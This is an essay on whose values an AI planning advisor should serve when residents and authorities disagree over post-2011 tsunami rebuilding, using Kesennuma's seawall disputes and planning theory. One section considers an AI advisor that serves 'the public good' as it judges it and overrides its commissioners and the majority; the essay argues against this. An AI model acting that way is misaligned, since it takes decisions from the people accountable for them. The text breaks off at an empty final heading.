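# Whose values an AI planning advisor should serve when communities disagree about rebuilding

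## Rebuilding after a tsunami and the job of a planning advisor

Reconstruction planning means deciding what to rebuild and where after a disaster has destroyed part of a town. After a tsunami, the main options are building a seawall, raising the land (filling low ground with soil so that people can build on it again) and moving homes away from the sea. Most towns combine them. An AI planning advisor helps by gathering opinions, running or explaining simulations, drafting options or recommending a plan, but people make the decision. The commissioner is the body that orders and pays for the advice, such as a city or a prefecture. Residents may want something different from the commissioner, and they seldom all want the same thing.

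Communities in north-eastern Japan have disagreed about rebuilding since the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. Police count 15,901 dead and 2,519 still missing, according to the South China Morning Post's *15 years after Fukushima disaster, Japan struggles with rising maintenance costs* (2026). The tsunami wrecked about 190 of the 300 km of levees and seawalls in the three hardest-hit prefectures, Iwate, Miyagi and Fukushima, and the government set out to replace them, in many places with much taller walls. The Taipei Times (2018) reported 395 km of new walls at a cost of ¥1.35 trillion, then about US$12.65 billion. The Bangkok Post's *Towering sea wall legacy of Japan's 2011 tsunami* gives a later count of 430 km of separate barriers, about 80 percent complete, so the earlier figure probably includes walls still under construction.

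Kesennuma, a fishing city of about 60,000 people in Miyagi, planned 106 seawalls, 72 of them higher than what stood there before. These figures come from *Tsunami-Stricken Town Resists “Great Wall” Mentality*, an account by a local politician and former journalist. Towns like this one rebuilt without AI advisors, so their experience is evidence about people and institutions, and any lesson for an AI system is an inference.

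### From the wall to the house

After the disaster, the Central Disaster Management Council, a Cabinet Office body, divided tsunamis into two classes. Level 1 tsunamis are more frequent, and seawalls should stop them to protect property and the local economy. Level 2 tsunamis are rare and the largest, like the one in March 2011. Seawalls don't have to stop these, so people are meant to survive by evacuating and by living elsewhere, although a Level 1 wall still weakens a wave that flows over it.

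The ministries in charge of the coast defined "more frequent" tsunamis as those that occur once in several decades to a hundred-odd years. The definition appears in a July 2011 notice to coast managers, *「設計津波の水位の設定方法等」について* (Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism [MLIT], 2011). They issued it quickly because towns needed to know how high the wall would be before they could plan anything behind it.

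MLIT's *設計津波の水位の設定方法*, an attachment, sets out the method. Officials first divide the coast into stretches based on the shape of the bays. For each stretch they plot the heights of past tsunamis from physical traces and written records, and fill gaps with simulations. They then pick the group of tsunamis that recur at Level 1 intervals, and the coast manager derives a design water level from that group. The coast manager is usually the prefecture, though cities run some small fishing harbours. The last step, turning the water level into a wall height, leaves room for judgement because the manager is to weigh landscape, environment, cost, upkeep and public use. In Kesennuma the resulting wall heights ranged from 5.0 m in the inner bay to 14.7 m on part of Koizumi Bay, according to Miyagi Prefecture's *気仙沼市における海岸堤防高について* (2013). Most of the old walls had been 2 to 4 m high.

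Planners then simulate the March 2011 tsunami again with the new walls in place to see which land still floods. That land becomes the hazard zone, where the city bans or restricts new housing by ordinance under Article 39 of the Building Standards Act. Satoru Imakawa, a Kesennuma city assembly member who has followed the rebuilding closely, reported in *危険区域と災害リスク* (2014) that the city's zone covered 13.9 square kilometres, 75 percent of the area that flooded in 2011. The restrictions there applied to homes, children's welfare facilities, hotels and hospitals with beds. Other cities varied their restrictions by area. Ofunato, in Iwate, designated 26 areas, according to MLIT. It banned housing in some of them and allowed houses in the others if they met rules on floor height and structure.

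A family could not rebuild its home inside the zone, but the city bought residential land there and helped the owners move. Imakawa (2025), in *東日本大震災の教訓*, a set of slides on the lessons of the disaster, notes that Kesennuma drew the zone wide with the victims in mind, including land where the simulation showed even a centimetre of water. The height of the raised land depended on the same assumption, that a Level 1 wall would stand in front of it and weaken the wave. New public housing, like any other housing, had to go where the zone allowed it.

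In the district of Himon, for example, the prefecture planned a Level 1 wall, but whoever prepared the simulation entered no wall. The simulation therefore showed the same ground flooding as in 2011, and all of it became a hazard zone, so the omission determined where people could build. *災害危険区域指定のための構造物設定* summarises the documents that revealed the error, which the city released after a disclosure request.

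By July 2018 Imakawa could trace what had become of 9,130 displaced households in Kesennuma:

| Outcome | Households |
|---|---|
| Public housing for disaster victims (76 of them outside the city) | 1,939 |
| Moved out of the city | 1,745 |
| Built or bought a home on their own, outside the hazard zone | 1,716 |
| Repaired a home outside the hazard zone | 950 |
| Own house on a relocation estate prepared by the city | 859 |
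| Private rented flat | 601 |
| Died before rehousing | 332 |
| Rebuilt on land that the city had raised and replotted | 135 |
| Other | 853 |

Relocation estates and raised, replotted land took up much of the planning, but fewer than one household in nine ended up with a house on either, and far more left the city.

A dispute over a wall is therefore also a dispute over homes. If residents win a lower wall, more of a Level 2 wave gets past it, and either the hazard zone grows or the land behind the wall must be raised further. A neighbour who wants to keep sight of the sea and one who wants to rebuild on the family plot are therefore both arguing about the height of the wall. A town can also decide where homes will go before it decides on the wall. Onagawa, in Miyagi, decided early against a seawall, put its housing on ground at or above the Level 2 height, and left the low land to industry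 and shops. In the Akahama district of Otsuchi, where residents were moving uphill, the wall was rebuilt at its old height. According to the Reconstruction Agency's *Coasts (seawalls, etc.) and rivers*, about 30 percent of the 621 wall projects were adjusted in ways like these, such as by lowering the wall or changing its position.

Kesennuma took the steps quickly and in the usual order. The prefecture published its wall heights in September 2011, and the city used them in its hazard simulation in the spring of 2012. On 11 May the mayor told the assembly that the prefecture did not intend to change the heights and that the city would proceed on that basis, according to the chronology in Imakawa's *気仙沼市の災害危険区域を巡る動き*. City officials promised to revisit the hazard zone if conditions changed. The zone was in force by that summer, while talks about some of the walls went on for years.

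### Who controls what

The central government wrote the standards and supplied the money. The prefecture set most of the wall heights. The city drew the hazard zone, chose the relocation sites, raised the land and built public housing. This split was awkward because the prefecture could be designing a wall while the city was setting the ground level behind it.

Landowners had leverage because both of the main programmes needed their property. In collective relocation, which dates from a 1972 law, the city buys residential plots in a dangerous area and develops safer land where the owners can move as a group. Owners take part voluntarily. After 2011 the government cut the minimum size of a new estate from ten homes to five, and the programme moved about 37,000 homes across 324 districts, according to the Reconstruction Agency's *Urban Development*. In land readjustment, owners keep their rights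 while the city redraws the plots and streets, raises the ground where necessary and gives each owner a new plot. This programme operated in 65 districts and generally took longer. Ownership could also delay rebuilding, since some communal plots in fishing villages had more than a hundred heirs.

Tenants had no plot to sell or exchange, so they had much less to bargain with. Their main stake was in where and when public housing would be built. Fishers had rights and livelihoods tied to particular harbours, which is why some small hamlets stayed separate after planners had considered merging them. Shopkeepers could often reopen inside a hazard zone, since the restrictions applied mainly to homes and to places that house or care for people, but their customers might by then have moved uphill. Many evacuees had found rented housing in other districts at public expense, and the Reconstruction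 Agency concedes that distance made their opinions harder to gather. Some settled there. The size of every plan depended on whether evacuees came back, which was the only decision they controlled.

All of them were working under time pressure. Temporary building bans, which stopped owners from building houses that would obstruct a future plan, ran for up to eight months in the worst-hit towns, and in some districts a second law extended restrictions to March 2013. The government hoped to finish all the sea defences in about five years, according to MLIT's *設計津波の水位の設定方法等について*. *Domestication of the Seawall in the reconstruction territories* (Kërçuku and Abe, 2024) describes how local governments had to submit a plan within a limited time to get reconstruction money. The funding framework was initially limited to ten years.

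Members of the government's own review panel disagreed about whether the deadlines did harm. One thought the ten-year limit had made it hard to build a thorough consensus with residents, while the chair thought a deadline had helped people to reach one. These are the opinions of experienced people, not measurements. The Reconstruction Agency gives some support to the first view. It observes that people often need about two years after a disaster before they can think calmly about rebuilding a home, and Kesennuma fixed its hazard zone in well under two years.

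Funding had the same effect. The central government covered the full cost of collective relocation if a city decided soon, so a city weighing its options in 2012 was spending little of its own money. The later upkeep of disaster housing and seawalls in the three prefectures costs more than US$923.7 million, the South China Morning Post reported, and some municipalities have complained that their facilities are too large to maintain comfortably.

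Residents acted together mainly through community councils, local bodies that negotiate a rebuilding plan with the authorities. These councils are part of *machizukuri*, roughly "community-making", a Japanese practice that goes back to the 1970s and regained prominence after the 1995 Kobe earthquake. In Naiwan, Kesennuma's old harbour district, a council of 35 local people held design workshops and negotiated the wall, the hazard zone and the replotting of land together, which made sense because each depended on the others. In Iwanuma, further south, a committee for a relocation site included people from the six destroyed districts and people already living around the site. It met 28 times between June 2012 and November 2013. Councils could propose and persuade, but the coast manager kept the formal power to set a wall's height.

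### What the advisor does

People did much of the advisor's job after the 2011 tsunami in Japan. Within three months of the disaster, the land ministry (MLIT) had hired consultants to study rebuilding options along the coast. In Kesennuma they surveyed residents on where they wanted to live and simulated tsunamis to work out how far to raise the land. Across 43 municipalities they collected opinions, drafted plans and took the drafts back to residents. The ministry took on this work because small town halls had lost staff and could not cope, one survey was cheaper than dozens, and the government wanted its own findings as a basis for laws and budgets. Some of these purposes were the government's rather than the residents', though they need not conflict.

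An AI planning advisor would take over some or all of four tasks. It would collect and summarise opinion, for instance by condensing the comments from a public meeting into a page for officials. It would run simulations, or explain existing ones to people whose homes are in the area simulated. It would generate options, which matters because nobody can choose a plan that was never proposed. It might also recommend a plan. The advisor's influence is most obvious when it makes a recommendation, but a simulation can affect the decision more than any recommendation does, as the case of Himon shows.

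Research on such systems in 2025 was strongest in analysis. Yang, Li and Biljecki (2025), in *Reasoning Is All You Need for Urban Planning AI*, write that AI already helps planners by predicting traffic, classifying land use and forecasting carbon emissions from buildings. They see the next step as recommending sites, allocating resources and weighing trade-offs. Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025), in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, divide AI's uses in sustainability research similarly, into data gathering, prediction and decision support.

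*Enhancing Demand-Oriented Regionalization with Agentic AI and Local Heterogeneous Data* (Noorani, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a working disaster-planning system built at the University of Florida. Its only job is to draw the boundaries of the areas for which a city plans. The user names a place and a hazard in ordinary language. An AI agent finds suitable map data and suggests which features should count, such as income, terrain or weak infrastructure. The user picks among them and says how many regions to draw, and an algorithm groups patches of land that are both similar and close together. The user can then change the inputs and try again. The researchers demonstrated the system on flood risk in Jacksonville but did not test it in a planning office, and they designed it for planners without coding skills, not for residents. The agent's list of features is still a first judgement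 about what makes one neighbourhood's needs similar to another's.

Yang and colleagues go further and write the whole planning problem as a formula. Their system would look for the plan *p* that makes the following sum as large as possible:

w₁ · o₁(p) + w₂ · o₂(p) + … + wₙ · oₙ(p)

Each *o* is a score for how well the plan meets one objective, such as equity or liveability, and each *w* is the weight of that objective. The plan must also satisfy hard constraints, such as zoning rules, that no score can outweigh. The system must give a chain of reasons that people can check. This is a proposal supported by argument, not trials, but it shows exactly where values enter. The proposal describes the weights as "stakeholder-specified", but it does not settle which stakeholders specify them or what happens when two stakeholders specify different weights.

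The constraints raise the same difficulty. In May 2012, the city of Kesennuma had to treat the height of the wall as fixed because the prefecture, which could choose the height, would not change it. An advisor working for the city would presumably have accepted that height and searched for the best plan for the town behind the wall, while the same software working for the prefecture could have considered other heights. Whether the software could take residents' objections to the wall into account would therefore have depended on who ordered the advice.

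Whose values should an AI planning advisor serve when the people with a stake in a place disagree about how to rebuild it, and people rather than the AI make the decision?

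## What it means for an advisor to serve someone

An advisor serves a person or group when their aims determine what counts as good advice. Giving honest figures doesn't determine whom the advisor serves, because someone still has to choose which wall heights to compare and which losses to count.

Suppose a prefecture wants to build a seawall, but a district opposes it because its residents plan to move uphill and want to keep their beach. An AI planning advisor could serve its commissioner, the prefecture, and look for the best way to build the wall. It could serve the majority of residents and recommend whatever most of them want. It could try to serve everyone affected by following a procedure that each of them could accept, including those who lose. Or it could serve what it judges to be the public good, which could mean recommending against the wall even if the governor and most voters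 want one.

### The neutral analyst

An advisor might try to avoid choosing whose values to serve by acting as a neutral analyst, who reports what each option would do and leaves the values to others. Some American planners recommended this in the early 1960s. They thought planners should study how cities work before stating any goals, since nobody had a reliable way to measure and rank values. The formula that Yang and colleagues propose also leaves the values to people, who supply the weights.

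Paul Davidoff was a lawyer and city planner who fought to get racially integrated low-income housing built in white suburbs. In *Advocacy and Pluralism in Planning* (1965), he argued that nobody can recommend a plan from a neutral position, because every recommendation depends on an objective. He concluded that planners should state the values behind their plans and argue for them openly.

*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) argues that even describing a problem involves values. It contrasts "tame" problems, such as solving an equation, with "wicked" ones, which include nearly all questions of public policy. People can agree on what a tame problem is and whether someone has solved it. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because the information a planner needs depends on the solution the planner has in mind. For example, tracing poverty to a lack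 of skills suggests improving schools, while tracing it to poor health suggests improving health services.

The wall dispute has the same structure. If the problem is that the sea can reach the town, the answer is a wall. If homes stood too low, the answer is relocation, and if people left too late, the answer is better evacuation. So many households left Kesennuma that one could also say the problem was losing residents. Rittel and Webber concluded that it makes no sense to talk of "optimal solutions" to such problems without severe qualifications. In Yang and colleagues' formula, the choice of objectives and weights supplies those qualifications, and most of the dispute would be about that choice.

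An advisor can still answer some questions as a neutral analyst. How deep the water would be on a plot, given a particular wall and wave, is close to a tame question. The Himon simulation left out the wall, so it was wrong regardless of what anyone thought of the wall. But an advisor can't choose which of these questions to ask without serving somebody's aims.

### The commissioner, or many commissioners

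The case for serving the commissioner starts from the premise that people should make the decision. The commissioner has the legal power to make it and answers to voters and courts for the result. An advisor that pursued some other aim would take part of the decision away from the body that answers for it, so the advisor should pursue the commissioner's aims, within the law. A practical advantage is that everyone knows who is responsible.

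The premise about answering for the result is weaker when power is divided. In Kesennuma, an advisor to either the prefecture or the city would have served a body that controlled only part of the decision, and residents had no single official to hold responsible for the whole. Commissioners can also have bad aims. Planners Network's *Advocacy and Community Planning* (2007) describes the planning profession Davidoff confronted as justifying the clearance of "slums" for urban renewal and siding with powerful property interests.

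Davidoff's remedy was to keep planners loyal to their clients but give more groups a planner. At the time, one public agency usually prepared the only plan, and the public could only accept or reject it. He wanted political parties, interest groups and neighbourhood protest groups to have their own plans, drawn up by planners who would argue for them as a lawyer argues for a client. This became known as advocacy planning. Davidoff thought low-income families needed such help most. The public agency would still decide, but it would have to compete for support, and its critics would have to propose better plans instead of only objecting.

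The advocate's work included drawing a plan, telling clients about their rights, helping them clarify what they wanted, and exposing bias in the other side's figures, much as a lawyer cross-examines a witness. An advocate could also try to change the client's mind. Davidoff held that citizens were included only if they could speak, understood the reasons behind a proposal, and could answer it in the planners' technical language.

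According to the editors who reprinted Davidoff's article, the sociologist Frances Fox Piven thought advocate planners were unwitting dupes of the system. In her view, angry groups needed power rather than plans, and would gain more by bargaining directly. The analogy with the courts also has a weakness, because a judge has to give reasons based on law and evidence, while a council can outvote the better argument. Marris (1994) discusses how legal advocacy differs from democratic politics in *Advocacy Planning as a Bridge Between the Professional and the Political*.

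Davidoff could reply that his advocate also helps the client organisation to grow and gain political strength, so a group needn't choose between plans and power. Japan's community councils offer some evidence for both sides. The Naiwan council had worked out its own position when it negotiated over the wall and the streets behind it, and elsewhere the authorities lowered or moved some walls. But the coast manager could refuse a council's plan, however good it was. A plan probably helps a group most when the other party already has some reason to bargain.

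### The majority

A town can have only one wall on a given stretch of shore, so some people will lose. If each resident's view counts equally and there is no neutral standard for who is right, following the majority gives everyone the same say. An advisor that served the majority would not need a theory of justice, which is attractive if Rittel and Webber are right that there is no objective definition of equity.

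However, people with equal votes can have very unequal stakes. A few fishing families may lose their livelihood to a wall that makes thousands of inland residents slightly safer. Davidoff wrote that the welfare of all and the welfare of minorities both deserve support, and he expected the tension between them to persist in planning. Which side has the majority can also depend on where votes are counted. The district's opponents of the wall may be a large majority there but a tiny minority in the prefecture. With three or more options, there may be no majority for any of them.

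Someone who favours the majority can answer part of this by setting limits first. Some protections would be what Yang and colleagues call hard constraints, and the majority would choose among the remaining plans. This is a reasonable way to run many votes, but it requires something other than the majority to set the limits. An elected assembly also already represents the majority, with more authority than an advisor reading a survey.

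### Everyone affected, through a fair procedure

The philosopher Iason Gabriel brought this idea into research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the right goals or values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argued that people reasonably disagree about morality, so the task is to find fair principles they can endorse despite this, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into AI.

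Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed the argument in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), which treats alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims. An AI system affects people who did not choose it, and its conduct should be justifiable to them. Because these people disagree about what is valuable, the justification can't assume one party's values. A fair process can produce principles that people with different values have reason to accept. AI systems should then be aligned with those principles rather than with their users' intentions.

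This suggests that a planning advisor should work as a mediator, who looks for terms the parties can accept, rather than as a neutral analyst, who would stop once everyone had the figures. The planning theorist Patsy Healey described planners as spending their days mediating among the people with a stake in a plan, interpreting regulations and improvising around institutional obstacles. The relocation committee in Iwanuma, where newcomers sat with their future neighbours, is a fair example of the setting for such work. Yang and colleagues also describe a group mode in which the AI system records where people agree and disagree and then drafts a revised plan.

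But people who disagree about the wall may disagree about the procedure too. The district may want only its own residents to vote, while the prefecture may want to include every town on the bay. An even-handed mediator can also favour the stronger side without meaning to. If the prefecture's plan goes ahead by default when talks fail, the prefecture loses little by waiting, while the district loses time and residents.

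People often accept a procedure whose results they dislike, as they do in elections, so agreeing on one is easier than agreeing on the wall. What happens if the parties fail to agree matters more, and they could settle that before they start. The district could also have its own advocate in the talks. With those two changes, this aim seems the best of the four for a dispute between public bodies and residents. But it is slow, and the mediator has to be willing to report that no agreement exists.

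### The public good

An advisor that knows a great deal about tsunamis, housing and public money might see when negligent commissioners and a selfish majority are both making a mistake. It does little harm by saying what it thinks best, since people are free to reject its recommendation. Davidoff comes close to this view when he says that a planner should argue for what he "deems proper".

Davidoff meant this for a world with many planners who would contradict one another. He objected to the independent planning commissions of his day, which rested on the belief that people of good will could find the right solution by talking a problem through. He thought there were no right solutions, only choices that somebody had to make and defend in public. Rittel and Webber likewise denied that a pluralistic society has an indisputable public good. If they are right, an advisor that serves "the public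 good" acts on its own opinion of what that is, or the opinion of whoever trained it. People's freedom to reject its advice also means less if it has already chosen which options they see.

An advisor still has a narrower duty to disclose danger. If it finds that a school would flood, it should tell everyone concerned, whether or not anyone asked, and leave them to decide how much risk or expense they will accept.

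### What the developers' rules say

AI companies publish rules on whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, the developers who build applications on the model direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The value of "care" covers other people and includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

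If the prefecture builds an advisor on such a model for its officials to use, the district's residents are neither developers nor users. They give it no instructions, although the model should still take their circumstances into account. If the prefecture puts the same advisor on a public website, a resident who types in a question becomes a user, but within limits the prefecture has set. A resident's standing therefore depends on who set up the system and who is using it, not on whether the resident lives near the wall.

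An advisor mostly serves whoever commissions it, within limits. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* listed "red-line" principles that put human safety and human rights first, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the 2026 revision left them unchanged. The revision also warns against models deciding for themselves what a user "really" wants or which future a society should choose. A model should instead point out consequences the user may have overlooked and help the user think. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as its own goal and not one for its models to pursue by themselves, since that would involve ruling on what is moral. This position rejects the idea of an advisor that serves the public good as the advisor sees it.

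Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for its Claude models, relies more on character and judgement and less on rules. The January 2026 version still makes a similar distinction. Claude acts on behalf of Anthropic, operators (the businesses and individuals that build on it) and users, but it should also consider other people's interests. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing it. For an advisor working for the prefecture, the other side would be the district.

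Gabriel and Keeling would find rules like these incomplete. They object to aligning AI with human intentions because intentions give too little guidance when several parties are involved and don't justify the system's conduct to the people it affects. The companies can fairly reply that a model that overrode its users in the name of everyone else would be more dangerous than one that followed them. Both points can be right if someone other than the model sets a fair procedure for it to follow. For example, a prefecture could instruct its advisor to treat the community council's objections as seriously as the views of the prefecture's own officials.

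The published rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases. A wall that one public body wants and another opposes would be a difficult case.

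### A test of models as planners

Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, tested whether language models can do planners' work. They wrote 405 scenarios based on American and Chinese licensing-exam material and university courses, then gave 25 models an American and a Chinese version of them. An AI judge scored the simpler tasks, and five planning academics and practitioners assessed the answers at the two highest levels, "analyse" and "evaluate".

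| Level | Typical task | Mean score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Pick the correct statement | 89.6 |
| Understand | Pick every correct statement about related concepts | 55.3 |
| Apply | Solve a specific planning problem | 76.2 |
| Analyse | Judge whether a claim about planning is valid | 81.8 |
| Evaluate | Supply the technical term for a described situation | 37.9 |

The best of the 25 models, Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged about 84 percent, and the worst about 39. Most were small open models, and none was among the strongest available in 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what an advisor could do now. No human planners took the test, so there is no professional baseline. The low figure for "evaluate" is less alarming than the label suggests, because models had to name a theory from its description, which tests vocabulary more than judgement.

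In a case that set the preservation of a neighbourhood against affordable housing, models typically listed the relevant factors and then said that the decision should balance everyone's interests. Deng and colleagues count this as a failure because a professional has to take a position. It would be a failure for an advisor acting as an advocate, but a mediator may have good reason not to take a position. A mediator would still have to say what each side would give up, which a call to balance everyone's interests leaves out.

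Deng and colleagues also claim that AI systems "structurally cannot provide" democratic accountability. They argue that a planning judgement gets its legitimacy partly from the participatory deliberation that produces it, and that AI systems produce their outputs without such deliberation. They assume this at the outset, and the test does not measure it.

The first part of the argument is persuasive, but the second describes only one way of using an AI system. The consultants the land ministry hired in 2011 were not elected either, and a report they wrote alone in an office would have had no more democratic standing than a model's output. But they took their drafts back to residents, and public bodies made the decisions. A commissioner could put an AI advisor's drafts through the same process.

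Accountability also requires someone who must explain the advice and who can suffer if it is wrong. A consultant can be questioned at a public meeting and can lose the next contract. An AI system can answer questions, but it has no career to lose. The commissioner therefore has to answer for the system's advice, which is possible only if others can see the instructions and inputs the system used. In Himon, the missing wall came to light after a disclosure request. So the claim holds for an AI advisor working alone, but it doesn't show that planning with AI must be unaccountable.

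### One shared advisor or one for each side

No documented rebuilding dispute has tested either arrangement with AI, so the comparison has to rest on what happened with human planners.

If the prefecture and the district share an advisor, they pay for one set of simulations and argue about the same numbers. A shared advisor can also look for trades. Residents who move uphill may need less protection on the shore, which is roughly how the Akahama district kept its wall at the old height. But somebody has to give the advisor its instructions. If the prefecture pays and says the height is fixed, the advisor has no reason to look for that trade. The district would also have to tell a system run by its opponent how much wall it would ultimately accept. Davidoff noticed that groups avoid committing to a plan because they can make deals more easily before revealing their position.

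Separate advisors would deal with both difficulties. The district's advisor could draft the option with the lower wall and check the prefecture's simulation for errors. Davidoff's main practical worry was the cost of hiring a professional planner, which he hoped foundations or the federal government would pay. AI could make planning help much cheaper, so a tenants' group or a fishing cooperative might have its own advocate, as the district council would. The prefecture would probably still have the better data and more staff to check the results.

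When AI advisors make it easy for groups to submit their own plans, officials have more to read. Kesennuma alone planned 106 seawalls. If several groups submitted a plan for each, officials would be tempted to have their own AI advisor summarise them, and how much of a district's case reached them would then depend on that advisor's summaries.

The advocates might also be copies of the same model. Davidoff expected opposing planners to find each other's biases, which works only if their biases differ. Two copies might accept the same doubtful assumption about the wave or the value of a beach, and the two sides would take the advocates' agreement as confirmation. Human planners who trained together share blind spots too, though less exactly. Using models from different companies should help somewhat, as should telling each advisor to attack the other's assumptions.

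Separate advisors are also easier to hold accountable. Davidoff objected to planning commissions partly because their members did not answer to the voters. Residents can't vote out an AI model or the company that writes its rules, and a district with few voters is unlikely to unseat a governor over one wall. If the district had its own advisor, it could at least change the advisor's instructions or replace it.

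In this dispute, it would be sensible for both sides to use the same flood model and for each to have its own advisor to propose plans and argue for them. Each side would have the right to change the model's inputs, including the height of the wall. This would address much of Davidoff's concern, because the district could make a better case to the prefecture, but very little of Piven's, because the prefecture could still build the wall.

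## When residents can be said to have agreed

An advisor that mediates has to recognise when the parties have agreed, and one that serves the majority has to know what most people want. Officials in Kesennuma judged agreement separately for each stretch of coast. By early 2016 the city considered the seawall plans for 80 of its 87 coasts broadly settled, an agreement rate of 92 percent, according to Imakawa's *震災 5年目の防潮堤* (2016). This rate is a share of coasts, so it doesn't show how many residents favoured the walls or how many had only stopped arguing.

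The word "agreement" covers several situations, and they need different evidence:

| Kind of agreement | What has to be true | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Everyone is in favour | An answer from each person |
| Majority support | More than half are in favour | A count, and the number of people asked |
| Consensus | Nobody objects strongly enough to block the plan | A real chance to block it, which nobody uses |
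| Negotiated compromise | Parties who wanted different things accept the same plan | A record of what each side gave up |
| Acquiescence | Nobody objects, for whatever reason | Silence |

Consensus depends on who can block a plan. In Shibitachi, a fishing harbour in Kesennuma, the district accepted a wall in September 2014 after the prefecture cut its height from 9.9 to 8.1 m. Some owners of the land under the planned wall still objected, and the prefecture dropped about 100 m of the 460 m wall, although other residents wanted all of it.

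In August 2013, a citizens' group asked Miyagi Prefecture how it recognised agreement to a project. The prefecture replied that it had no guidelines, but considered a district to have agreed when, after repeated discussion, the general will of its residents was to approve the project.

### How much power a meeting hands over

Residents' agreement to a plan means little if their refusal would not have changed it. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation for the American housing department, turned this idea into a scale. Her paper *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks public involvement on eight rungs by how much power it gives to people who had none.

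On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials hold meetings to win support or to correct the attitudes of those who come. Informing and consultation are higher because people learn about the plan and can comment on it, but no one has to act on their comments. Under placation, a few residents advise on a committee while officials keep the right to decide. Residents begin to gain power at partnership, where they can negotiate. Under delegated power they hold most of the seats, and under citizen control they run the programme.

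Arnstein's example of a bad consultation is a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, where 300 mostly hostile residents demanded to know why they had no part in writing a funding proposal. The officials called for a show of hands on each part of it, starting with who was in favour of a health clinic. The vote could show majority support for the clinic, but it did not cover the residents' complaint about who had written the proposal.

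Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder oversimplifies by setting powerless citizens against powerful officials, although neither group is uniform. She defended this by saying that each side usually sees the other as a single bloc. The simplification is a serious limitation in a rebuilding dispute, because when residents disagree among themselves, giving power to "the residents" means giving it to only some of them.

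### Koizumi

The prefecture planned its largest wall at Koizumi, in the south of Kesennuma, where the environment ministry had listed the beach among Japan's hundred best for bathing. The wall was to be 14.7 m high and almost 100 m wide at the base, and to join a river dike for a combined length of 4.6 km. Most of the land behind it was farmland, since the people who had lived there were moving uphill.

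Officials first presented the wall on 24 June 2012, at a meeting about the disposal of tsunami debris. People had come to hear about debris processing, which was about to start in the district, and nobody asked about the wall. On 16 October about 120 residents attended a briefing on the wall and the river works. They asked about drainage, a boat landing and access to the river, but the prefecture's summary contains no objection to the wall's height. Residents knew little about how the prefecture had arrived at that height. Imakawa reported in 2014 that the detailed data behind the city's wall heights became public only when a citizens' group obtained them in September 2013.

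Miyagi Prefecture took the lack of opposition as agreement. Its *中島海岸・津谷川に関する検討 WG の設置について* dates the district's consent to a briefing on 27 November 2013. The same document set up a working group of local representatives to deal with remaining requests. Some residents called the approval a sham, circulated petitions and appealed to the central government.

In May 2014 the prefecture showed residents simulations of five cases, including the planned wall, a wall at the old height and a design that used the coastal highway as the defence. It reported that the alternatives would make flooding worse upstream. Residents saw this comparison six months after the prefecture had recorded their consent.

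The working group could discuss the riverbank, the river mouth, the beach and the coastal forest. Residents had asked for a young member but did not get one. One member proposed simulating more alternatives, but another answered that the prefecture had already examined four, that people had died there and that the work should go ahead. According to the group's own record, it was then the "general will" of those present to reject the proposal. A separate panel of experts had little more freedom. Its minutes show that officials told it the wall's height and position could not change, and that one member had to ask permission to speak as if they could.

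The last meeting before construction was on 29 July 2014. *Tsunami-Stricken Town Resists “Great Wall” Mentality* reports that high-school students presented an alternative plan, pleaded for more discussion, and wept when they failed. The prefecture's minutes record objections but no such plan. One speaker, from the generation that would live with the wall, did not want its protection. Another asked about an alternative shown on national television, and officials replied that nobody had submitted it to them. The prefecture built the original design, and the estimated cost rose from ¥22.3 billion to ¥49.4 billion.

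The prefecture had a better case than this sequence suggests. Members of the working group also spoke that evening, and nearly all of them wanted the wall as soon as possible. Some had lost their homes, and one had served 35 years in the fire brigade, which lost two members in the tsunami. Another claimed that 99 percent of people had agreed at gatherings in the three parts of the district. Governor Yoshihiro Murai had made a similar claim in December 2013, saying that almost everyone in Koizumi wanted the wall and that the opponents were a handful of residents and people from elsewhere. He later said that supporters were not saying anything in particular, which is plausible, since people who expect to get what they want have little reason to protest.

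Tashiro and Sakisaka (2015), in *Model Analysis of Residents’ Consciousness Regarding Seawall Construction*, also report that most residents of Kesennuma had accepted the plans. Their 2014 survey of 150 households nevertheless found significantly stronger disagreement in Koizumi than in the city as a whole, even though people in Koizumi were more aware of the protection a wall could give. They add that residents found it difficult to express their opinions. This makes the 99 percent claim doubtful, because a reluctant person would find it hardest to object at a neighbourhood gathering.

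A member of the working group suggested another reason for the silence. When they first heard about the wall, some residents had asked whether the highway could serve the same purpose. Officials said no, so the residents put their effort into the move uphill. The member thought this might have grown into the rumour that arguing about the wall would delay the new housing estate. Officials said at the July meeting that it would not. Anyone who had kept quiet because of the rumour did so to get a house sooner, and could have held any opinion of the wall.

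Most Koizumi residents may well have wanted the wall. But in November 2013 the prefecture had evidence only that they had acquiesced, and it recorded this as agreement. On Arnstein's ladder of participation, the early briefings count as "informing" and the working group as "placation". Giving residents more power might not have changed the wall, because the best-organised residents wanted it built.

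Some of the harm to the district was social. Waseda University's *Issues surrounding the seawall construction plans proposed by the Japanese government* (2014) argues that the government worked in the wrong order. When officials draw up a wall and then ask for consent, neighbours have to take sides before they have discussed what kind of town they want. Maehama, another district of Kesennuma, decided that summer to write its own tsunami defence plan. Eighteen months later the city still planned a 9.8 m wall there, saying that the district wanted one, so starting with the residents does not necessarily lead to a smaller wall.

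### Uranohama

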